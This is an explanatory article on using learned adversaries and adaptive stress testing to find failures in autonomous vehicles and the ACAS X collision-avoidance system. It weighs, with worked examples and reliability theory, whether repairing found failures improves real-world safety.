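# Testing autonomous systems with learned adversaries, and whether fixing what they find improves real-world reliability

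## Why engineers train adversaries to find failures

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a walking robot, acts on its own readings of the world without a person directing each move. Before releasing one, engineers need evidence that it is safe, and they gather much of that evidence in simulation. One method uses a learned adversary, a program trained to make the system fail, usually by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error). The adversary may steer other cars, create a gust of wind or corrupt a sensor reading. Engineers can then try to repair the weaknesses it exposes, but it is harder to determine whether those repairs make the system more reliable outside the simulator.

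### A car at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes a deliberately simple example. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at about 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty two-lane road, and a pedestrian is about to cross. At every time step, the adversary sets the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, as well as four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. It replays the scene many thousands of times, adjusting these six values until the car hits the pedestrian, and then keeps looking for a more probable way for the same collision to happen.

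In one version of the scene, the adversary hardly had to interfere. A pedestrian who started four meters from the middle of the lane and kept walking ended up in front of the car. The driving program reacted only to people already in the road, so it had too little time to brake if someone stepped off the curb at the wrong moment. The obvious repair was to make the program also check for people beyond the curb.

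When the pedestrian started two meters closer, the adversary caused a collision by turning the pedestrian toward the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for that collision and concluded that it didn't show the designer what to improve. Both runs still counted as successes for the adversary, because the researchers had defined success as any collision. They had also chosen a driving program they knew was unsafe, because they wanted to show that the search worked. So the example shows how an adversary finds a weakness, but it is poor evidence that adversaries find weaknesses nobody suspected.

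### The basic terms

The driving program in this example is the *system under test*, the autonomous system whose failures the engineers are looking for. A *disturbance* is anything in the environment that the adversary may control, here the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors. A *disturbance model* is a probability distribution giving the likelihood of each disturbance in normal operation. Engineers can construct one from expert knowledge or learn it from data, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021).

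The crosswalk model was a bell curve centered on zero, so the average pedestrian held a steady course and large swerves counted as improbable. Real pedestrians respond to the car and may or may not be paying attention, but Koren and colleagues left modeling that behavior to later work. When an adversary finds a "likely" failure, the failure is therefore likely according to a model that may be crude.

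Reinforcement learning, as the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes it, programs a learner by rewarding its actions without specifying how to accomplish the task. Four terms recur:

- The *state* describes the situation at one moment. At the crosswalk it is the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car.
- An *action* is what the learner does next, here the choice of the six numbers.
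- The *reward* is the score that follows. A run that ends without a collision costs the crosswalk adversary at least 10,000 points, and each step on the way costs a little more the less likely the action was.
- The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a run goes up.

That reward is highest for the collision that needs the fewest strange events. This is the central idea of adaptive stress testing (AST), which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a failure under a disturbance model. Roboticists normally use reinforcement learning to train a robot in a given environment, but AST keeps the robot fixed and trains the environment instead.

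All of this is part of *safety assurance*, the work of building justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It usually produces a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use.

### Why engineers cannot wait for failures to happen

The obvious alternative is to operate the system and count what goes wrong. For serious failures the numbers are discouraging.

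Suppose a system fails independently on each trial with probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than p, a tester needs that chance to be 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

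In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars, treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

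The benchmark fatality rate later rose to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. At the 2025 rate, the requirement is about 272 million miles, close to the original figure.

The 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the same binomial reasoning gives roughly 435 million miles. Measuring the car's fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, according to Kalra and Paddock. If the car is 20% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of showing that it is safer would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Less serious events require far fewer miles. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles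 would show with 95% confidence that the car's crash rate is no higher than theirs.

Whether these totals are enough also depends on where the cars drive. A member of a mailing list for safety engineers observed that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would roughly settle the question for crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers in the comparison. Engineers call those frequencies the *operational profile*. A million miles on empty desert highways would reach the required total but provide very little evidence about reliability on city streets.

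Kalra and Paddock treat the car as a complete unknown until it starts driving, but no developer is in that position. A researcher who reworked their problem with colleagues makes this point in the mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that failure-free miles should add to whatever confidence the developer could justify beforehand. This seems right and makes the task less hopeless, though the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. It also makes the safety case depend heavily on evidence that developers collect before the car goes on the road, and adversarial testing might supply some of it.

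Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, has now driven about the distance in question. Through June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. But they covered those miles while carrying passengers, so the total could not have informed the decision to start. Waymo describes its road data as retrospective and says it uses a safety case to judge readiness before each release. Software updates further complicate the count. If engineers repair a fault after 200 million miles, an older version of the software drove those miles, and someone has to argue that the record still applies to the new version.

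### What an adversary is for

Engineers put learned adversaries to three different uses, and a result that is excellent for one can be nearly worthless for another.

Engineers most often use learned adversaries to find failures. A full sequence of disturbances, x, has probability p(x) under the disturbance model and produces a run f(x). *Falsification*, as Corso and colleagues use the term, is the search for any x for which f(x) violates a stated safety requirement. A more demanding version is the search for the x with the highest p(x) that ends in failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for wanting the most likely failure: it reveals a weakness that engineers can address, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. This bound applies to each sequence separately, so the total probability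 of failure can be much higher. For example, ten thousand distinct failure sequences, each with a probability of one in ten million, add up to one failure in every thousand runs.

An adversary can also help estimate the failure rate, which is the probability that a sequence drawn at random from the disturbance model ends in failure. The number of collisions an adversary produces does not measure this rate, because the adversary was trained to produce collisions. Statisticians correct for this with importance sampling, in which they sample rare events more often than they occur and weight the results to keep the estimated rate accurate.

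Finally, an adversary can supply training cases. In *adversarial training*, engineers train the system under test on the conditions that the adversary has found, so that it learns to handle them. Variety matters because an adversary that repeatedly finds the same collision shows that the system can fail, but provides little training for other failures. Once a system has trained on a set of failures, its good performance on that set is no longer independent evidence that it is reliable.

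### The alternatives

Random simulation is the simplest alternative to training an adversary. Engineers draw disturbances from the disturbance model, run the simulator and count failures, which gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in simulation. But the 3/n rule applies to simulated miles too. A car as safe as the average human driver would go about 92 million simulated miles between deaths, so nearly all of the computing would simulate uneventful driving.

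Hand-written scenarios avoid the waste and are easy to repeat and explain, but they cover only the situations their writers thought of. Engineers also tend to simplify them by limiting the number of other road users and their possible actions. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn that this may remove the complexity that produces rare failures.

Formal verification uses a mathematical model of the system to either find a failure or prove that none exists. No amount of testing can prove that a complex system has no failures. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can verify properties of small neural networks by analyzing their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. A learned adversary doesn't need access to the system's internals and can test anything that runs in a simulator.

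However, an unsuccessful search proves little, because the adversary may have settled on one unpromising region and missed a failure elsewhere. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer call this problem local convergence. They write that their method is "not a silver bullet" and requires accurate models of everyone in the scene. In practice the approaches complement one another, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026) covers falsification, failure estimation and formal methods as parts of a single subject.

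### From a found failure to a safer system

Suppose an adversary finds a collision, and engineers change the software until the collision no longer happens. This change makes the car safer on real roads only if five conditions hold.

1. The failure could arise in operation. A pedestrian who walks straight off the curb is an everyday event; one who swerves into the path of a car is much less so. The behavior of the simulated traffic matters too. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, report that popular simulators typically move other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A replayed car will not brake for someone who cuts in front of it, so a simulated crash may be one that any human driver would have prevented.

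2. The physical system shows it too. Real tires, brakes and cameras differ from simulated ones, and this *simulation-to-reality gap* can create failures that exist only in software. It can also hide real ones.

3. The repair removes it. Engineers can check this by running the same disturbances again, which makes it by far the cheapest step to establish.

4. The repair covers related failures and adds no new ones. The crosswalk car might learn to stop for one pedestrian at one walking speed and still hit a faster one. Or it might begin braking for everybody who stands near a curb, including people waiting for a bus, and the driver behind might run into it.

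5. The removed failures were frequent or severe enough to matter. If a fault accounts for one crash in ten thousand, a perfect repair lowers the crash rate by 0.01%, which no fleet could ever detect. What counts in the end is *delivered reliability*, the probability that the system works without failure in actual use after testing and repair.

The conclusion holds only if every step in this chain holds, and no single kind of evidence covers them all. A search in simulation shows that a failure exists in the simulator, and the disturbance model gives a rough first idea of whether it could happen in the real world. Only a physical test can show whether the real machine fails in the same way. Retraining experiments show whether a repair works. If researchers then run a *re-attack test*, training a fresh adversary against the repaired system, they also learn something about related and new failures.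 Statistical methods can estimate how often failures occur if the disturbance model resembles the operational profile, and mathematical theory can establish the conditions under which removing failures improves reliability at all. Hardware trials can test several of the steps together, but usually over a small number of runs. Records of deployed systems come closest to measuring delivered reliability, but a falling crash rate does not identify which repair caused it or whether an adversary helped find the fault. Standards bodies and regulators have to decide how much of this evidence is enough.

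## Theory: when does fixing a found failure make a system more reliable?

Repairing a failure improves a system by as much as that failure would have harmed it in use. A learned adversary tends to find the failures it can reach most easily, which may be common in ordinary use or so rare that nobody would have encountered them. Software engineers faced the same uncertainty long before learned adversaries existed. Testers who searched for bugs found many, but it was unclear whether this produced better programs than using the software as customers would and repairing whatever broke.

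### Hunting for failures or waiting for them

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues analyzed this dispute mathematically in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability* (1997) and extended the analysis in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998). In *debug testing*, as they define it, testers choose inputs that they expect to cause failures. In *operational testing*, testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile and see whether any cause failures. A learned adversary automates debug testing, choosing inputs through training instead of a tester's intuition.

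Earlier researchers had mostly judged a testing method by its chance of finding at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead judged it by delivered reliability, which is how reliable the system is after engineers have repaired everything the tests exposed.

They use the term *failure region* instead of "fault", because programmers can usually fix the same failure with many different changes and may disagree about which line was wrong. A failure region is the set of inputs that a particular repair turns from failures into successes. An input can be a long sequence of events, such as a whole trip in a driverless car. Below, "fault" is shorthand for a failure region.

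Each fault has two numbers attached to it. Its failure rate, q, is the probability that one ordinary trip sets it off. Its detection rate, d, is the probability that one debug test does. A fault survives T debug tests with probability (1 − d)ᵀ, and if it survives it goes on causing failures at rate q. Adding up over all the faults gives the expected failure rate after testing and repair:

- Debug testing: the sum of qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ
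- Operational testing: the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ

The second formula is the first with d replaced by q, because tests on ordinary trips trigger a fault as often as ordinary use does. Both formulas assume that testers notice every failure, no two faults overlap, the tests are independent, and every repair completely fixes its fault and breaks nothing else. An adversary that learns from one run to the next violates the independence assumption, so its d is at best a rough average.

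With a single fault and equal numbers of tests, debug testing produces the more reliable program whenever d is larger than q. If the same budget allows T_D debug tests or T_O ordinary ones, debug testing is better when d × T_D exceeds q × T_O, provided d and q are small. With several faults, the result depends on how well the tests find the faults that matter.

### An example with three faults

Suppose a driving program has three faults and nothing else wrong with it.

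| Fault | Failures per trip | Share of the risk | Chance that 20,000 ordinary trips expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 86% |
| B | 1 in 1 million | 0.99% | 2% |
| C | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 0.02% |

An adversary finds B and C, and engineers repair both. This removes two of the three faults but lowers the failure rate by only 1%.

Twenty thousand ordinary trips would probably have done far more good. The chance that they expose A is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 86%, and on average they cut the failure rate to about a seventh of its original value. Usually A is found and fixed, and the program then fails about once in a million trips, but about one time in seven the trips miss A and the testing achieves almost nothing.

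Once A is fixed, the advantage shifts from ordinary trips to the adversary. Another 20,000 ordinary trips have only a 2% chance of finding B. To match the 86% chance they had of finding A, testers would need two million trips for B and 200 million for C. An adversary with a 1% chance of exposing B on each run would need about 200 runs. By the cost rule, each of those runs could cost 10,000 times as much as an ordinary trip before the adversary became the more expensive way to find B.

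It is sometimes better to start with debug testing than with operational testing. Frankl and colleagues give an example with one fault that causes a failure on one run in 1,000 and 19 faults that each do so on one run in 10,000. Debug testing in this example is very good at finding the frequent fault and hopeless at finding the others. After 400 tests, it gives a slightly better program, with an expected failure rate of 0.00226 against 0.00250 for operational testing. Operational testing draws level after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the rate is 0.0007 with operational testing and 0.0019 with debug testing. The better order therefore depends on which faults debug testing is good at finding, which the testers generally don't know.

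### Finding more and gaining less

Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which a program has one serious fault and a great many trivial ones, and the tester is equally likely to hit any of them. Nearly every failure the tester finds is therefore trivial, so debugging "goes on and on with apparent success" but hardly improves the program.

Skill at finding failures doesn't necessarily prevent this. In another of their examples, one big fault causes a failure on 1% of runs, and five small ones each cause a failure on 0.1%. Testers have six tests to bring the total failure rate down from 1.5% to 1%, so they must find either the big fault or all five small ones. The debug tester aims one test at each fault, with a 1% chance of hitting the big one and a much better chance of hitting each of the others.

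| Method | Chance of finding any fault | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, 100% chance of hitting each small fault | 100% | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance of hitting each small fault | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance of hitting each small fault | 96.9% | 4.1% |

The debug tester in the last row is 500 times better than chance at finding each small fault and almost always finds at least one failure. Yet it is less likely to reach the goal than random operational testing, which gets six chances to find the big fault while the debug tester gets one. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, and the goal is set at the level that most disadvantages the debug tester. The debug tester still achieves a slightly lower average failure rate, 1.24% against 1.44% for operational testing. But its chance of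 reaching the goal falls from certainty to 4.1% while it remains very good at finding faults, so the number of failures found is a poor guide to what the testing achieved.

Frankl and colleagues also studied how a tester should divide effort among faults when the detection rates must add up to a constant. A tester who can run only one test should put all the effort into the most frequent fault. As the number of tests grows, the tester should spread the effort more evenly, but never favor a rarer fault over a more frequent one. Adaptive stress testing follows the same logic when it favors likely failures, provided that its disturbance model resembles real use.

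### Testing a program whose faults are unknown

These examples start from a known list of faults. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) instead treats the program under test as one of many that the same developers might have written, each with different mistakes.

The main example has ten possible large faults, each present in a tenth of the programs, and 20 possible small faults, each present in nine programs out of ten. When present, a large fault causes a failure on one run in 500, and a small fault on one run in 50,000. The debug tester has the same small chance of hitting any fault that is present. Debug testing and operational testing are about equally likely to produce a failure on the first test, but the expected improvement in reliability is nearly 13 times larger with operational testing, because the failures it produces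 come mostly from large faults.

Debug testing catches up after 16,384 tests, when both methods have cut the average failure rate to about a ninth of its original value. But about 10% of the debug-tested programs still contain a large fault, compared with practically none of the others. After twice as many tests, debug testing leaves an average failure rate 6.5 times lower than the other method does, but 1.2% of the debug-tested programs still contain a large fault and fail about as often as an average untested program.

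A company that writes hundreds of small programs might accept a few bad ones in return for a better average. But a company with a fleet of driverless cars installs the same program in all of them, so if that program is one of the bad ones, every car has the large fault. That seems a good reason to keep doing some ordinary testing even when testing with an adversary does better on average.

Pizza and Strigini also considered an ideal debug tester who knows where all 52 possible faults might lie, but not which are large or which are present. This tester checks the 52 places in random order, with one test each. After 40 tests, the two methods again have equal averages, but 21% of the debug-tested programs still have at least one large fault, compared with 3.5% for operational testing. After 12 more tests, the ideal tester has removed every fault. A real adversary has no such list, and there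 is no obvious point at which its search is complete.

Both examples use invented numbers, and Pizza and Strigini say they know of no evidence for a "typical" pattern of faults. Evidence about how often real faults cause failures has to come from records of software in use.

### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

In the best-known study of failure records, published in 1984, Ed Adams traced the failures reported over several years in nine of IBM's most widely used software products to their origins. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his results. About a third of the faults that IBM repaired would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. The pattern was very similar across all nine products.

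The two rarest of the eight classes accounted for 61.6% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see. At the other end, 1.4% of the repairs fixed faults that caused 53.7% of the failures. If an adversary were equally likely to hit any of these faults, most of the failures it found would be ones that almost no user would ever see.

Cobb and Mills calculate from this table that testing matched to real use is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as testing that tries to cover every path through a program. The exact multiple deserves little weight, because they were promoting a development method that relies on testing matched to real use, and they assumed that coverage testing is no better at finding frequent faults than rare ones. But the table supports a large advantage wherever that assumption is roughly true.

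Operational testing finds faults more slowly as the system becomes more reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

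*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives an upper limit on the expected failure rate that remains after testing and fixing. The chance that a fault with failure rate q survives T ordinary tests and then causes a failure on the next one is q(1 − q)ᵀ. This chance is small when q is large, because the tests would probably have caught the fault, and also when q is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is largest when q equals 1/(T + 1), where it is still below 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. A program that began with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate below N/(eT), whatever the rates of the individual faults. For the three faults and 20,000 trips above, the limit is 5.5 failures per 100,000 trips, and the true expected value is about 1.5.

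Bishop's limit applies only while people keep using the system in the same way. In Bishop's example, a program has two branches of equal length. If the tests sent 99% of the runs down one branch and users later split evenly between the two, the limit becomes 17 times worse, but if the tests had split evenly, a later move to 99% would have left it unchanged. Extra tests of rarely used code improve the limit most, so directed testing can be justified, regardless of today's failure rate, as protection against a change in use, such as a taxi fleet's move to a snowier city. The factor of 17 does not carry over to a driving program built on a neural network, because Bishop counts how often each segment of code runs, and a typical network runs much the same code on every input.

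### When repairs go wrong

All the formulas so far are based on perfect repair. But according to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most of the failures he traced began with an attempt to fix another failure.

Suppose that each repair of the driving program has a 1% chance of introducing a new fault that causes a failure on one trip in 100,000. On average, a repair then adds one failure per ten million trips. Repairing A or B is still clearly worthwhile. Repairing C is a mistake, because C causes one failure per 100 million trips and the repair adds ten times as many on average. If the adversary keeps finding faults like C and engineers repair each one, the program will slowly become less reliable.

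Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can raise the failure rate without limit, and that nobody can ignore this risk in a safety-critical system. They see only one way to become confident that a repair did no harm: running the repaired software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. For a new fault as rare as the one just imagined, 95% confidence would require about 300,000 failure-free trips. A re-attack test may expose some new faults sooner.

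Frankl and colleagues count a change as a fix only if the new program fails on no input that the old one handled correctly. Learned systems probably make this condition harder to meet. In ordinary code, programmers can often confine a change to one part of the program, which gives them some chance of meeting it. Retraining a neural network changes weights that it uses in many situations, so new failures can appear in situations very different from the one that prompted the repair.

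The repair may also fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes a school district's failed attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause was "end-to-end" learning, in which training shapes the whole path from sensor readings to driving decisions, because it is hard to work out which new training data would remove an unwanted behavior.

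Koopman notes in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that even a successful repair casts doubt on the earlier safety record. Another contributor still recommends calculating what the evidence would prove if the system never changed. If a safety claim fails even under that favorable assumption, there is no need to argue about the updates.

### The heavy tail

Removing a few frequent faults from the IBM products helped a great deal. Koopman has argued since 2018 that driving may not offer such easy gains. His slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), compare two imaginary cars. Each car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles.

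The first car is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise and meets each kind once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds and meets each one once every 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing reveals about 1% of them, or roughly a thousand. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

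Bishop's formula separates the two cars in the same way. It bounds the first car's expected rate of surprises after testing at one in 27 million miles. The bound for the second car is one in 27,000 miles, which is useless because the car performed far better than that before any repairs.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when rare events are so numerous that together they account for much of the total. In the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving cars until they fail and then fixing the failures. He wants cars that can also recognize an unfamiliar situation and stay safe while they work out what to do.

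It is still uncertain how heavy the tail is. Koopman's slide on the subject has a question mark in its title. By 2026 he was more confident that the tail is heavy, citing the enormous number of ways ordinary things can combine. A car may have seen people, poles and signs thousands of times, but a stop sign on a fixed post with a pedestrian leaning on it means something different from a stop sign on a pole in a construction worker's hand.

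A learned adversary can cover simulated miles much faster than a fleet can drive real ones, which helps it find rare failures. It is less useful for finding failures caused by conditions its designers did not anticipate, because it can combine only the disturbances they gave it. An adversary that controls cars and pedestrians, for example, will never discover a problem with a flooded road. It may still find combinations that no designer imagined, so Koopman's objection that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" is too strong as it stands.

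### Repairing whole classes

Koopman's arithmetic assumes that every surprise needs a separate repair, and that assumption is the one most worth challenging. Suppose instead that the second car's 100,000 surprises fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that a good repair for one member fixes the whole family. The car would meet a member of any given family about once in a billion miles. The same testing would turn up the same number of surprises, but they would reveal about 63% of the families. After repairs, the car would go 2.7 million miles between surprises, compared with 1.01 million if each surprise needed its own repair.

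So the value of a found failure depends heavily on how far its repair generalizes. Teaching the crosswalk car to look beyond the curb, for example, would protect many pedestrians in similar situations. Koopman accepts that generalizing from observed events to classes of unusual situations will help. The theory can't establish whether retraining on an adversary's discoveries produces such general repairs, so that has to be tested empirically.

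### Severity

Another reply to the argument from frequency is that some failures harm people more than others. Koopman writes that "risk matters more than frequency in life-critical systems", and Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the consequences of failures.

Suppose fault A only scrapes a bumper, while B and C each do a thousand times as much harm. Multiplying each fault's failure rate by its harm shows that A accounts for 9% of the expected damage, B for 90% and C for 1%. Repairing B and C with the adversary's help therefore removes 91% of the expected damage, even though it seemed to achieve little before we accounted for harm.

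Koopman and Widen object to judging a driverless car by its net risk alone. They argue that an acceptably safe car must meet several criteria at once, including that it does not shift risk onto vulnerable people and does not drive negligently. On that view, engineers may have to fix a rare failure that endangers children near a school even if the fix barely changes net risk.

Even when failures differ in severity, testers still need to consider how often each one occurs. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying their results separately to each level of severity, and among fatal failures a common one is still worse than a rare one. But fatal failures are rare in any system close to release, so ordinary testing is very unlikely to find them. Frankl and colleagues conclude that debug testing is the only method that offers some hope of improving such systems further. This is the best theoretical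 argument for a learned adversary, though they warn that the search may be badly matched to the faults that are actually there.

### Running the search again

Training the adversary a second time is a natural response to that warning. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove that repeating a method helps less than it would if the repetitions were independent, unless the method finds every fault equally easily.

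If an adversary misses one fault in 10% of training runs and an equally harmful fault in 90%, its average miss rate is 50%. A fault then escapes two training runs 41% of the time on average, the mean of 0.1² and 0.9². This is higher than the 25% obtained by squaring the average miss rate, because a fault that escaped the first run is probably the harder one to find. If a different method with the opposite strengths replaces the second run, each fault escapes both methods with probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.

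Two different testing methods can find more faults together than they would if their misses were independent, provided one is strong where the other is weak. Random simulation and a learned adversary may be such a pair, since random simulation is good at finding frequent faults and a learned adversary can be good at finding rare ones. Two adversaries with the same reward and the same permitted disturbances probably aren't.

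### When the search finds nothing

Failure-free adversarial runs don't give a statistical bound on the failure rate in operation, because they aren't drawn from the operational profile. This matters when the adversary eventually stops finding failures and the developer wants to count that as evidence of safety. If 20,000 trips drawn from the operational profile had no failures, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 1.5 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

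The rule works for ordinary trips because each fault's detection rate equals its failure rate. If adversarial runs were independent, the same algebra would show that the detection rates probably add up to less than 3/20,000. But Frankl and colleagues note that a fault's detection rate in debug testing need not be related to its failure rate in use. Fault A, for example, might appear only when rain covers a camera lens. If the adversary can't simulate rain, it will never detect A, so the system could pass a billion adversarial runs and still fail on one trip in ten thousand.

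With an additional assumption, failure-free tests against an adversary can bound the failure rate in ordinary use. If engineers could show that the adversary samples every possible failure at least ten times as often as ordinary use does, then 20,000 independent failure-free runs would bound the ordinary failure rate at 1.5 in 100,000. That is a tenth of the bound that the same number of failure-free ordinary trips would give. But if the adversary neglects even one possible failure, the bound no longer holds.

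Engineers can give every failure some chance of being sampled by mixing in ordinary runs from the disturbance model. If one run in ten is ordinary, the full set of 20,000 runs samples every failure at least a tenth as often as ordinary use does, and the bound is 3/2,000. But the 2,000 ordinary runs alone would give the same bound, so the 18,000 adversarial runs add nothing to the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the simulated world.

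A determined search that finds nothing is some evidence that a program has no serious fault. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the program contains such a fault, and that the adversary would find it 90% of the time if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the engineer's probability should drop to about 9%. This figure is only the probability that a fault exists, and doesn't measure how often the fault would cause a failure.

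It also depends entirely on the 90% figure. Pizza and Strigini observe that nobody can measure a tester's ability on the faults of the program under test, because those faults are unknown, so the figure has to come from the tester's record on many similar programs. Developers could instead plant faults and count how many the adversary finds, but planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

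## Simulation searches for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) steers an adversary toward likely failures by penalizing it for every unlikely event it uses. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision. The developers of ACAS X received the results while they were still designing the system, so this is a good test of whether AST changed a real product.

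### How the adversary keeps score

AST treats the search as a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices with partly random results. What happens next depends only on the current state and the latest action. In AST, the state is the full state of the simulator, including the internal state of the system under test.

The reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end of a run, the adversary receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. This is zero for a certain event and more negative for less likely ones.
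- If the run ends in failure, the adversary receives a fixed bonus, which can be zero.
- If the run ends without a failure, the adversary loses points equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to failing. For two aircraft, this is the distance between them at their closest approach.

Lee and colleagues assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent, so the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities at each step. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities ranks runs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest score is the most likely failure.

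Consider three invented encounters between two aircraft, each lasting four steps, with a bonus of zero for a collision.

| Run | Probability of the pilot's action at each step | Probability of the run | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.0036 | Collision | −5.6 |
| Sudden dive | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 0.00007 | Collision | −9.5 |
| Ordinary flight | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.66 | Miss by 2,000 feet | −2,000.4 |

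AST ranks the slow drift first. It is about 49 times as likely as the sudden dive, even though the dive looks like normal flying until the last step.

The miss distance guides the adversary before it has caused any collisions, because a miss by 500 feet scores better than a miss by 2,000. Engineers have to make the penalty for a miss larger than the penalty for the unlikely events needed to cause a failure. If they measured the miss in nautical miles, ordinary flight would lose only 0.3 points for missing, and its score of about −0.8 would be the best of the three, so the adversary would learn to avoid collisions.

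The standard reward also leaves out severity. Once the adversary has found a failure, it can raise its score only by finding a more likely one, so a minor collision scores the same as an equally likely deadly one.

### Searching with random seeds

A simulator's internal state is often inaccessible. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave Lee and colleagues ACAS X as a compiled program that they could run but not inspect. They worked around this by controlling only the simulator's random numbers.

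A computer's random number generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same *seed*. If the adversary chooses a seed at each step, it determines the disturbance without needing access to the disturbance itself. It can also return to any earlier moment by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds up to that point. The simulator only has to output the probability of each disturbance, the miss distance, and whether the run has ended or failed.

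To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also features in programs that play the board game Go. The starting situation is the root of a tree, and each seed is a branch leading to a new situation. Each simulated run has four stages:

1. Starting at the root, the algorithm repeatedly follows the branch with the highest estimated score plus an exploration bonus. The bonus is c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that branch, and c sets how much it explores.
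2. Now and then it tries a new seed. In the two-aircraft tests, a situation visited N times could have about 0.5 × N^0.85 branches, or about 25 after 100 visits. Without a limit, the algorithm could keep trying new seeds and never learn which ones were promising.
3. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds the situation and finishes the run with random seeds.
4. It uses the total score to update its estimates for every branch it followed, and it saves the best run so far.

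At first this is much like random simulation, because random seeds produce disturbances with the probabilities the disturbance model assigns. Later runs concentrate on branches that came close to a failure. However, the algorithm can't make small adjustments to a promising seed, because seed 42 might produce a gentle turn and seed 43 a steep dive. An adversary that sets the disturbances directly doesn't have this problem, but the simulator has to allow it.

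### Near collisions with ACAS X

Large airliners in the United States must carry a collision avoidance system, and ACAS X was designed to replace the existing one, TCAS. Both tell pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

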